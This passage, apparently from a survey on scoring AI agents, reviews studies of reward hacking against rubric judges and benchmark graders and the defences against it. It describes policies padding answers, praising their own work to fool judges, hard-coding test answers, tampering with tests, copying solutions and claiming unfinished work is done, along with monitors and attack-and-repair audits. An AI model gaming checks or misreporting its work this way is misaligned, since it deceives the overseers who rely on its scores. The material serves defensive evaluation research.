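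The o3-mini judge was most accurate at grading whether results matched the paper (F1 of 0.94), followed by whether experiments ran (0.82), and least accurate at grading whether code was correct (0.72). But nearly all the credit it awarded was for code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main test, scored 35.4% on code criteria, 1.8% on running experiments and 0.7% on results. These models are long out of date, but a scorer using newer ones should still measure the judge's accuracy separately for each type of criterion.

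More recent judges agree with people more closely, at least on whether a whole run succeeded. Rosset and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7 between their judge and people, roughly the same as between people. Their judge wrongly accepted 1% to 8% of unsuccessful runs, compared with at least 45% for the judge from WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge, two earlier systems. Rosset and colleagues credit their judge's design, but the earlier systems also used older models, which may explain part of the difference.

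*CUA-Universe* (2026), which covers agents working in 16 applications, reports the highest agreement. Three annotators reviewed 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected, without knowing its scores. Of the accepted runs, 475 were full successes and five were partial successes. Of the rejected runs, 25 were full successes. With the two groups weighted by their actual frequency, agreement was 97.0% and kappa was 0.94.

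Judges that look for faults can err in the other direction and report faults that aren't there. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment. All five annotators agreed on 68 of 100 runs, and the judge gave the same answer on 67 of those. In a second sample, an expert reviewed 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. The expert found no violation that the judge had missed, but confirmed only 36 of the 50 flags. If each flag set a run's score to 0, more than a quarter of those zeros would be undeserved.

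Agreement on success or failure doesn't show that partial scores are right. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* tested those scores more directly by asking people which of two runs at the same task was better. The checklist score agreed with their preference 73.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a judge that gave each run a single overall score. The checklist score's correlation with people's ratings of progress was only 0.38, though higher than the single-score judge's 0.22.

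Part of the problem is that people also disagree about progress. The annotators' overall ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.466, which can be interpreted like a kappa score. When pairs of annotators judged individual criteria, they agreed on all 12 that the study compared. That is a tiny sample, but it supports asking people and models about one criterion at a time.

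## How trained models exploit rubrics and judges

A judge that agrees with people on ordinary runs may stop agreeing with them once a policy trains on its verdicts. A policy that earns reward from the judge's mistakes learns to produce more work that the judge gets wrong. As a result, a, the share of unmet criteria that the judge accepts, can rise during training, although the formula for a run's expected score treats it as fixed.

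A rubric score can also be too high when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose an agent writes the email about the missing receipt and makes up a story about a stolen wallet. The rubric requires an explanation but has no criterion requiring it to be true, so even a judge who applies the rubric correctly would give the email full marks. A better judge would only fix errors in applying the rubric, such as accepting an email that doesn't explain why the receipt is missing.

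Most experiments on these two problems train a model to write a single answer to a question, without tools or files, so their results apply only partly to agents.

### Credit for what isn't there

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was a judge's score on that rubric. In each subject, they trained the model once with a cheap, weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B.

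Every 25 training steps, three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions on the same rubrics. This panel had no influence on the training. Its verdicts show how much of the credit that the policy had just gained was undeserved:

exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

The sums run over all the criteria of all the test questions. The criterion's weight is w, N is 1 if the training judge accepts a criterion that it rejected 25 steps earlier and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge newly accepts all three requirements of the receipt email, which have weights 4, 3 and 3, and all three panel models reject only the explanation, which has weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%.

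| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Any judge that makes mistakes will wrongly accept a few criteria it rejected last time, so a rate above zero doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge. A rising rate is better evidence, though it could partly mean the policy is running out of real improvements to make. The test scores make exploitation the more likely explanation. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The medical policy's score on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians,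 rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

Using larger models did not reduce exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with GPT-4o-mini on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's own mistakes, since its members had an F1 of about 0.80 on answers that medical and science experts had labelled. GPT-OSS-120B had the same F1, while GPT-4o-mini had 0.76 in medicine and 0.745 in science. GPT-4o-mini was therefore only four to six points worse on ordinary answers, but it gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B over the course of training.

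### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model write a one-sentence reason for each of the 53,447 wrong credits, then sorted the reasons into three groups. The table gives examples of these groups using the receipt email.

| What the judge does | Share of wrong credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The email gives the receipt's date but leaves out the amount |
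| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The email apologises for the missing receipt, and the judge infers that the user lost it |
| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | The email asks about the rules on missing receipts, when it should ask the department to accept the claim |

The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. As training went on, the policy mostly produced more of what the judge had been getting wrong from the start, rather than more sophisticated exploits.

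In the largest single subtype, at 32.9%, a criterion requires two things and the answer supplies only one. The judges already had instructions to reject a criterion unless every part of it was met, so those instructions weren't enough. Splitting such criteria when writing the rubric is more promising. Judging each criterion in a separate call changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points on the medical answers.

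### Self-praise, flattery and other tricks

Real judges have many preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one preference at a time. In their training environment, CHERRL, the reward is

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

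where b is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The planted features were particular words, good wishes to the reader, praise of the answer itself, and a particular layout. Because the rubric score is recorded separately, it is possible to see when a policy starts collecting the bonus at the expense of the task.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of task, with a separate training run for each feature. They considered exploitation to have started once the bonus had created a visible gap between the reward and the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

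| Planted preference | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Good wishes | Did not emerge | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Particular layout | Step 301 | Did not emerge |

Policies found a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. In the first 60 steps of the instruction task, the odds that an answer contained the favoured words were 1.09 times as high for good answers as for poor ones. For self-praise the ratio was only 0.53, so training on the rubric score at first pushed self-praise down, and both self-praise runs still looked fine at step 400. Six training runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that a run that shows no exploitation early on isn't necessarily safe.

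Self-praise also lowered scores the most. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the untrained model scored 31.7 and the model trained without a planted preference scored 33.3. The models trained with one scored between 23.7 (self-praise) and 27.3. On HealthBench, training without a planted preference raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with planted self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The models that learned to use the favoured words or good wishes still scored slightly above the untrained model, at 44.4 and 43.2, so some of their improvement was real.

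The losses didn't appear on every test. On Arena-Hard, a general test that also uses a model judge, the self-praising model from the instruction task scored 10.5, versus 8.5 for the model trained without a planted preference. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that some of the learned habits also raise scores from that test's judge. If so, checking a trained model with another judge can miss the problem when both judges give higher scores for the same habits.

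Policies also learn to praise their own answers when nobody has planted a preference for self-praise. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with rubric rewards. Some of the models had first been trained to imitate answers that a larger model wrote while seeing the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of those models' answers for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. One answer, which was supposed to derive a formula from statistical physics, stated that the derivation was complete, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long, and the judge gave it full marks. Another model's answer, which did write out equations, got 0.648.

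### Why a policy finds one weakness and not another

Two of the eight planted preferences never took hold, and Wang, Hao and colleagues think the policy may simply have produced those features too rarely to discover the bonus. A separate set of experiments supports this explanation. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare an answer to a maths problem with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept absurd answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each absurd pattern they calculated

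exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a policy produces 256 answers per step. If 0.5% of them use pattern A and the judge accepts A 90% of the time, about 1.2 answers per step earn reward through A. If 2% use pattern B and the judge accepts B only 60% of the time, about 3.1 earn reward through B, so the policy should exploit B first.

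This prediction was right in all 12 of the main training runs in which exploitation occurred, but the pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six of them. An ordinary model almost never produced the patterns (19 in 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues had to teach them to their starting models. Rubric judges have weaknesses that models exploit more naturally, since a fluent policy will partly meet criteria and confidently describe its own work without being taught to. If answers written to satisfy a rubric contained self-praise, it makes sense that self-praise spread in models that had imitated them.

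Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, reinforces attempts that get more reward than the average for the same problem. On a hard problem, an attempt that succeeds through a trick may be the only one to get any reward, so GRPO reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as it would on an easy problem.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether accurate judging is enough. They had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those from the untrained model, once with the rubrics and once without. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the answers had changed.

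| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should include, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% was on being correct or on leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Writing more is an easy way to satisfy a rubric of this kind. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

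The 78.4% may partly reflect the judges' instructions. The judges in the comparison without rubrics had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The rubrics neglect these qualities, so judges with different instructions might have rated the trained model higher. The comparison also included no human judges. Still, all three judges' ratings for factual correctness fell, and few patients would accept more errors in exchange for a more complete answer.

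A more balanced rubric seems to track overall quality better. HealthBench puts 22.5% of its weight on correctness and things to avoid. On its questions, judges with and without the rubric preferred the same answer 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on the original questions. The questions also differ, so the rubric's balance may not fully explain the higher agreement. Training the same policy on the same questions, with and without extra criteria for faults, would be a more convincing test.

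### Making the judge harder to fool

A stronger judge is the best-tested remedy. In medicine, it kept the exploitation rate at 15% to 21% and reduced the loss in overall quality, as rated without the rubrics, from 2.26 points to 0.95. In science, it reduced the loss from 1.65 points to 0.31. The trained models still had lower overall quality than the untrained ones, because a stronger judge still grades only the criteria in the rubric.

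A stronger judge also has to be harder to fool, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges with accuracies of 0.979 and 0.933. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the less accurate one in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as a correct answer on 63% of problems, while the other accepted it on 13%.

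A more specific remedy for self-praise is to give it no credit. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work by He and colleagues, who saw models add long self-evaluations to fool the judge and proposed criteria against the practice. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested such a rule by having the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions not to credit mere claims of correctness. The average score of the self-praising models fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of their reward had depended on the judge crediting such claims.

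They also trained models that had first learned in a different way, by writing their own answers while a larger model that could see the rubric guided each next word. Only 1.7% of these models' answers were flagged, and regrading lowered their average score from 0.894 to 0.889.

Because the regrading took place after training, it shows that the rule catches a known trick, but a policy trained under the rule from the start might find another. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes a more general approach, in which a program checks whatever it can and the judge sees only the material that a criterion requires. For example, if the judge sees only the derivation, a closing paragraph that claims the derivation is complete can't affect the grade.

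### Dropping criteria at random

If the rubric never changes, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each step and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all attempts at the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

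They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The table gives results for this model, which has 8 billion parameters. The late figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

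| | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score at any step | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, late score | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, criteria wrongly credited late on | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| Science, best score at any step | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, late score | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, criteria wrongly credited late on | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |

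Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria left the late score slightly below the one without dropout.

The gains in medicine may be partly due to chance. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, but Yang, Guo and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped, and it scored 26.2 and 23.1 late in training. That three-point difference between identical set-ups exceeds the larger model's two-point gain in medicine. The seven-point gain in science is well above that difference, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

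Many rubrics state one requirement in several ways, which weakens dropout. If three criteria are near-copies and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also grouped similarly worded criteria and dropped each group as a whole. This raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from comparing the later run of each method on the medical model that they trained twice. In the earlier runs, grouping scored 1.1 points lower.

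Another, simpler remedy is to stop training before the model gets worse. In the table, even without dropout, the best version of the model beat the late average with dropout by about one point in medicine and ten in science. Finding that version requires a stronger judge, but only for occasional evaluations, which cost far less than using that judge for every reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer together as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In all four training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The signal can show that training against a weak judge has stopped improving the policy, but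 it can't detect a bad rubric, because the policy can learn to follow that too.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Omissions have to be fixed in the rubric itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for them with a loop of attack and repair:

1. An attacking model writes a bad answer that still satisfies every criterion.
2. A judge without the rubric's blind spots, because it assesses quality directly, confirms that the answer has a serious defect.
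3. Another model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses credit.
4. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the defect and keeps the other valid criteria.

In one of their examples, the rubric requires only the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. For the receipt email, an attacker would probably soon think of the stolen wallet. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and hardly lengthens the rubrics. On one set of tasks, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66.

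The repaired rubrics were tested on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They gave the better answer the higher score 77.09% of the time on average, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Accuracy was only 71.69% when the attacker described a possible defect instead of writing out the bad answer.

They then trained three small models with each kind of rubric and scored them on three general tests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 33.64% with repaired rubrics and 32.38% with the next-best kind.

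The evidence on reward hacking is indirect. The repaired rubrics did best on every measure that adjusts for length or style, which suggests that the policies weren't just writing longer answers. But these tests don't measure how often a policy in training found a defect that the attacker had missed. The loop depends on a model recognising the defect, so a judge that believes the claim about the stolen wallet will leave the rubric unchanged.

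### A judge that uses the finished web page

The closest test on agent work comes from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen Team trains coding models to build web pages. The team's first judge applied a rubric of about 26 items per task to the source code and screenshots. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people in only 34% to 41% of head-to-head comparisons. The head-to-head figure matters more for training, which depends on telling one attempt from another.

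When static judges of this sort supplied the reward, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code, which is the same exploit as writing long medical answers.

The team's remedy is to test the page in use. One model plans actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens, and a judge scores the recording against the rubric. Extra code that does nothing leaves no trace in the recording. Training with this judge led to higher test scores than training with the static ones, and code length stayed stable, even though the judge could still read the source.

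The Qwen Team also used the interactive judge to select training examples from four attempts at each task. The resulting model scored 84 in a human evaluation, up from 78 before the extra training. This comparison doesn't separate the judge's contribution from the benefit of more training. The team has also worked on using software tests as rewards, which raises different problems, such as agents looking up the solution.

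How well the results on written answers apply to an agent depends on what the judge reads. They should apply fairly directly when the agent produces text, such as a research report or the receipt email, because the judge reads the same kinds of half-met criteria and confident claims. *Gaming the Judge* found that judges overrate web agents that merely sound confident. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar exploit in self-improving agents, where one change raised the score by matching the judge's phrasing without adding anything of substance.

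Most of these tricks stop working when a program or a browser inspects the result, but the rubric can still leave out what matters. If the rubric rewards an agent for everything it adds and never penalises extras, a trained agent may learn to attach every receipt in the inbox, just as the medical policy learned to mention every symptom.

The percentages from the experiments on written answers shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models, judges or tasks. The trained models in those experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and several of the judges are now old. A judge's accuracy can also change a great deal from one set of agent tasks to another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune its instructions, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories.

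## Testing the scorer before relying on it

The builder of a grader can find many of the faults described so far by having it score a few attempts whose correct scores are already known. The trials below use the four revised checkpoints for the expense claim, each worth 0.25: the right receipts in a trip folder, the right amount on every line, an explanation of the trip's purpose, and a claim that has reached the finance department.

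| Trial run | Correct score | What a wrong score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | Some check passes without any work |
| Does only the easy parts: creates an empty claim and submits it | 0.25 | An easy step also passes a check meant for a harder one |
| Imitates the expected output: copies every receipt in the inbox into the trip folder | 0 | The check looks for the right files but ignores the wrong ones |
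| Solves the task by an unusual route: copies last month's claim and corrects every field | 1 | A check depends on the route or the format |
| Follows the reference solution | 1 | A check is broken, or nobody can do the task as written |

The first two trials could catch a mistake in this list. Suppose the program checks the amounts by searching for a line that doesn't match its receipt, and passes the check if it finds none. A claim with no lines will pass, and a missing claim may also pass. If both do, the agent that does nothing gets 0.25, and the one that submits an empty claim gets 0.5. Requiring the expected number of lines fixes both scores.

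Published benchmarks contain similar mistakes. One in τ-Bench gave a score of 38% to an agent that returned empty responses. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends running a do-nothing agent on every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw. This works best if criteria about leaving things unchanged can only deduct points, as in *PPT-EVAL*.

Partial credit needs a stricter version of this check than binary scoring does. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 20 software projects that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. It accepts a task only if a do-nothing agent fails it and the reference solution passes. That is enough for its official score, which is all-or-nothing. But an agent that changes nothing would fail a typical *SWE-EVO* task yet pass about 91% of its tests.

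The author should compare the scorer's results with the expected ones checkpoint by checkpoint, since two mistakes can cancel out in the total. A half-finished claim that should pass the checks on receipts and amounts might instead pass those on receipts and submission, and still score 0.5.

### Looking for mistakes in both directions

A task's author has just written down the usual solution and is likely to miss unusual ones. *OSWORLD 2.0* therefore uses other people and models to check each task. A coding agent first writes tests that implement the scoring rules and exercise the expected solutions. Two people then complete the task independently and check that the instruction is solvable and the weights are balanced. Finally, several leading agents attempt the task, and their runs can reveal solutions the author didn't anticipate.

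The developers also run two audits. One checks for undeserved credit. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route through several places and the grader checks only that the route passes through them, an agent could earn credit for a driving route. Other loopholes involve files, browser storage or project data that an agent can alter without doing the work. Reviewers look for these loopholes by hand and in the recorded runs, and coding agents write tests that try to exploit them.

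The other audit looks for correct work that the grader marks down, for example because of a harmless formatting difference. If there is a limited range of valid answers, the developers loosen the check to accept them. Otherwise, they make the instruction more specific or drop the task.

Both audits are worth doing because fixing one mistake can cause the other. A grader that required an exact match with the author's own walking route would reject the driving route, but it would also reject an equally short walk along different streets.

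Some unusual routes are hard to classify. Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface on 45 of the 108 tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, and GPT-5.5 on 27, for instance by changing system settings or forcing applications to close. Whether such a run deserves credit depends on what the user would allow, so the task author should specify this in the instruction.

Audits like these probably don't catch every mistake. GPT-5.5 labelled runs by four models on the benchmark, and people verified the labels. Depending on the model, 31% to 43% of runs showed a possible mismatch between the task and its scoring or environment. The label also covers expired sessions and resets, so the share of wrongly scored runs may be much lower.

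Unfair checks may also push agents towards cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit most of the tests. On nine of the problems, the tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's rules.

| Agent | Hard-coded test answers on the 9 unfair problems | On the other 145 |
|---|---|---|
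| Codex, with GPT-5 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0 |

Nine problems are a small sample, and these models are old. But the difference is large, and it plausibly arose because an honest solution to some of the problems had almost no chance of passing.

### Attacking the grader on purpose

Trial runs find only the mistakes that someone has thought to test for. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to search for others. The agent works out how a benchmark scores its runs, compares the code with a list of known flaws, and then tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. It has to use the benchmark's official entry point, and only the information and actions an agent under evaluation would have.

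The table gives a remedy for each of the eight kinds of flaw in the list. Most of the remedies come from a checklist that Wang and colleagues published for benchmark designers.

| Flaw | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | Run the grader somewhere the agent can't reach |
| The agent can find the answers | Keep reference solutions out of its files and off the sites it can visit |
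| The grader runs the agent's output as code | Read the output strictly as data |
| The agent's text can pass for instructions to a model judge | Mark clearly where that text begins and ends |
| Text matching is too loose | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers |
| The scoring logic has gaps, such as an error that doesn't count as a failure | Run a do-nothing agent on every task |
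| The grader trusts results that the agent could have written | Recalculate them outside the agent's environment |
| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | Grant only what the task requires |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks, and its exploits earned nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. As with *PartHackBench*, these results come from a deliberate attacker.

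Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones. After one round of repairs, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Several of the others had weaknesses in their basic design that small repairs couldn't remove, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

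On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%. The share fell to zero on WebArena and the original OSWorld, though a different attacker might still find exploits. A repair can make the grader reject honest work, so the author should repeat the reference and unusual-route trials after each repair. Because repairs can change scores, *OSWORLD 2.0* publishes each set of corrections as a new release and compares results only within a release.

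### Unearned passes in real runs

In a September 2026 study, Luo and colleagues examined what agents had done in 3,810 runs that received full marks on five benchmarks. A program first flagged suspicious steps, such as reading a project's version history or contacting outside websites. A model then judged whether the agent had earned its pass, a second model challenged that verdict, and a third model decided when the two disagreed.

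A run counted as a confirmed violation only if the evidence showed that the agent had deliberately used an illegitimate method to influence its grade. Some other passes were unearned because the grader had accepted wrong or incomplete work. The table shows four models' results on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in existing software. The last column excludes both kinds of unearned pass.

| Model | Tasks attempted | Passed | Confirmed violations | Other unearned passes | Earned passes |
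|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 (74%) | 39 | 0 | 13 (19%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 (51%) | 4 | 0 | 32 (46%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 (100%) | 71 | 2 | 31 (30%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 (92%) | 0 | 4 | 92 (88%) |

Each company's newer model has a lower official score than its predecessor but is far ahead when only earned passes count. Comparing earned passes also has problems, because a model that copied a solution might have managed without it, and access to version history and the internet may have differed between models. On the other four benchmarks, confirmed violations made up at most 16% of any model's passes.

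Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the automatic verdicts matched theirs on all 31. The other eight were presumably the hardest to judge, so the method is probably less accurate on ordinary samples.

Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks, with results similar to BenchJack's. In one, they removed the reference solution from the version history, and the recorded exploit stopped working. But the environment still held a readable copy of a hidden test, and the agent found it in one of seven new runs. After they deleted the copy, the agent passed honestly in one of four more runs and did not access the hidden test in any of them. Benchmark authors therefore need to test a repair with fresh runs as well as a replay of the old exploit, to see whether agents find another way in.

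### Attempts that earned nothing

Careful preparation can stop exploits from earning reward, even if agents keep trying them. Before releasing their benchmark, Desai and colleagues told agents to look for ways to cheat on each task, and fixed 12 exploits the agents found. They also added integrity checks that set the reward to 0 if, for example, an agent has changed the tests or the program that runs them.

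They then audited 1,300 runs, five attempts at each of the 20 tasks by each of 13 combinations of agent and model. A model judge read each run's full record, submitted work and grader output. In 13.8% of runs, the agent at least tried an exploit, and in 10.2%, or 132 runs, it submitted work that contained one. None of those 132 runs earned the official reward.

The share of runs with a submitted exploit ranged from 26% for GPT-5.5 to none for MiniMax M2.7. Desai and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the audit can miss an exploit that leaves no trace in the record. If such an exploit succeeded, the run would look like an honest pass.

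One agent, whose task required at least 3,000 passing tests, tried to add 3,005 dummy tests, much as in the earlier example of empty tests. Such exploits are attractive because they take less work. Across the benchmark, attempted exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as honest runs at the same task.

### Test tampering and monitoring

Agents also look for exploits during training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained models to fix software problems, using target tests to determine the reward. The team first removed known leaks from the tasks, such as later versions of the code that contained the fix. It then recorded how often runs with various suspicious behaviours passed.

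| Behaviour | Share of runs | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Tampered with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampered with the program that runs them | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Retrieved an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Runs with tampering passed less often than average, which suggests that the team's precautions kept tampering from helping agents pass. But the pass rate may also be lower because agents tamper mainly when they are already stuck. Retrieving a solution still seemed to help.

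The team therefore added a monitor that checks the record of each training run and reduces the reward when it finds a suspicious pattern. The next table compares results for models trained with and without the monitor, averaged over three benchmarks. A pass counts as hacked if the run triggered the monitor and as clean otherwise.

| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked passes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
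| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Someone who saw only the test results would have concluded that monitoring made the model worse. But the monitor also determines which passes count as clean, so a pass that used a new trick the monitor missed would be counted as clean. To reduce this risk, the team regularly had a model review recent runs and added any new tricks to the monitor's list.

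The introduction to *The Verification Horizon* credits these gains to both quality filtering and monitoring, but the comparison is between models with and without the monitor. The quality filter is a model that inspects each task and removes it if the instruction is unclear or the tests don't match the instruction. Some tests, for instance, required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake. In a separate experiment, training on filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

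Tasks that no attempt had solved were especially likely to be faulty. So if every agent scores 0 on a task, the task may be broken, and its author should inspect it before calling it hard.

### When a small exploit is enough

Most of this evidence concerns binary scores. BenchJack counts the tasks that an exploit can pass, Luo et al. examined only runs with full marks, and Desai et al. and the Qwen Team used all-or-nothing rewards. Under binary scoring, an agent that exploits one check earns nothing if it fails another. With partial credit across 27 equal checkpoints, it earns 0.037 for exploiting one and 0.37 for exploiting ten.

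Agents do attempt exploits of this size. Claude Code hard-coded answers in three runs on Gabor and colleagues' fair problems, each time for only a few of the tests. None of these runs passed every test, so binary scoring would have given them no credit, but scoring by the fraction of tests passed would have credited every hard-coded answer that matched.

Partial credit can also weaken anti-cheating tests that work well under binary scoring. Desai and colleagues calculate partial scores as a diagnostic, mostly from the share of tests passed. They warn that a run can fail an anti-cheating test and get an official reward of 0, yet still have a high partial score. If a suite has 99 ordinary tests and one anti-cheating test, an agent that passes the 99 by cheating gets a partial score of 0.99. Failing an anti-cheating test should therefore void the whole score instead of counting as one more failed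 test.

The attacks also have to be more thorough. Someone should try to pass each checkpoint without doing the work it stands for, which means about 27 separate attacks on an average task in *OSWORLD 2.0*. A coding agent could do much of this.

An audit of real runs should include unfinished ones, since exploits that earn only partial credit won't show up among the full passes. Runs that pass a late checkpoint but fail the earlier ones it normally depends on are a good place to start. Some will turn out to be valid solutions by an unusual route, in which case the earlier checkpoints need correcting.

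## Reporting runs that ended unfinished

Two runs at the same task can both score 0.6 for different reasons. One agent was still earning credit when its time ran out, and more time might have helped it. The other stopped with an hour left and told the user that everything was done, so the user may not know that anything is missing. Even a carefully tested partial score doesn't distinguish these runs, so a scorer should record four other things about each run.

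| What to record | Possible values | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Binary completion | Yes or no | Whether the user has the whole result |
| Why the run ended | The agent stopped, the budget ran out, or the software failed | Whether a larger budget might have helped |
| Budget left | Minutes, steps or tokens | Whether the agent could have kept working |
| The agent's claim | Complete, incomplete or none | Whether the user knows that work is missing |

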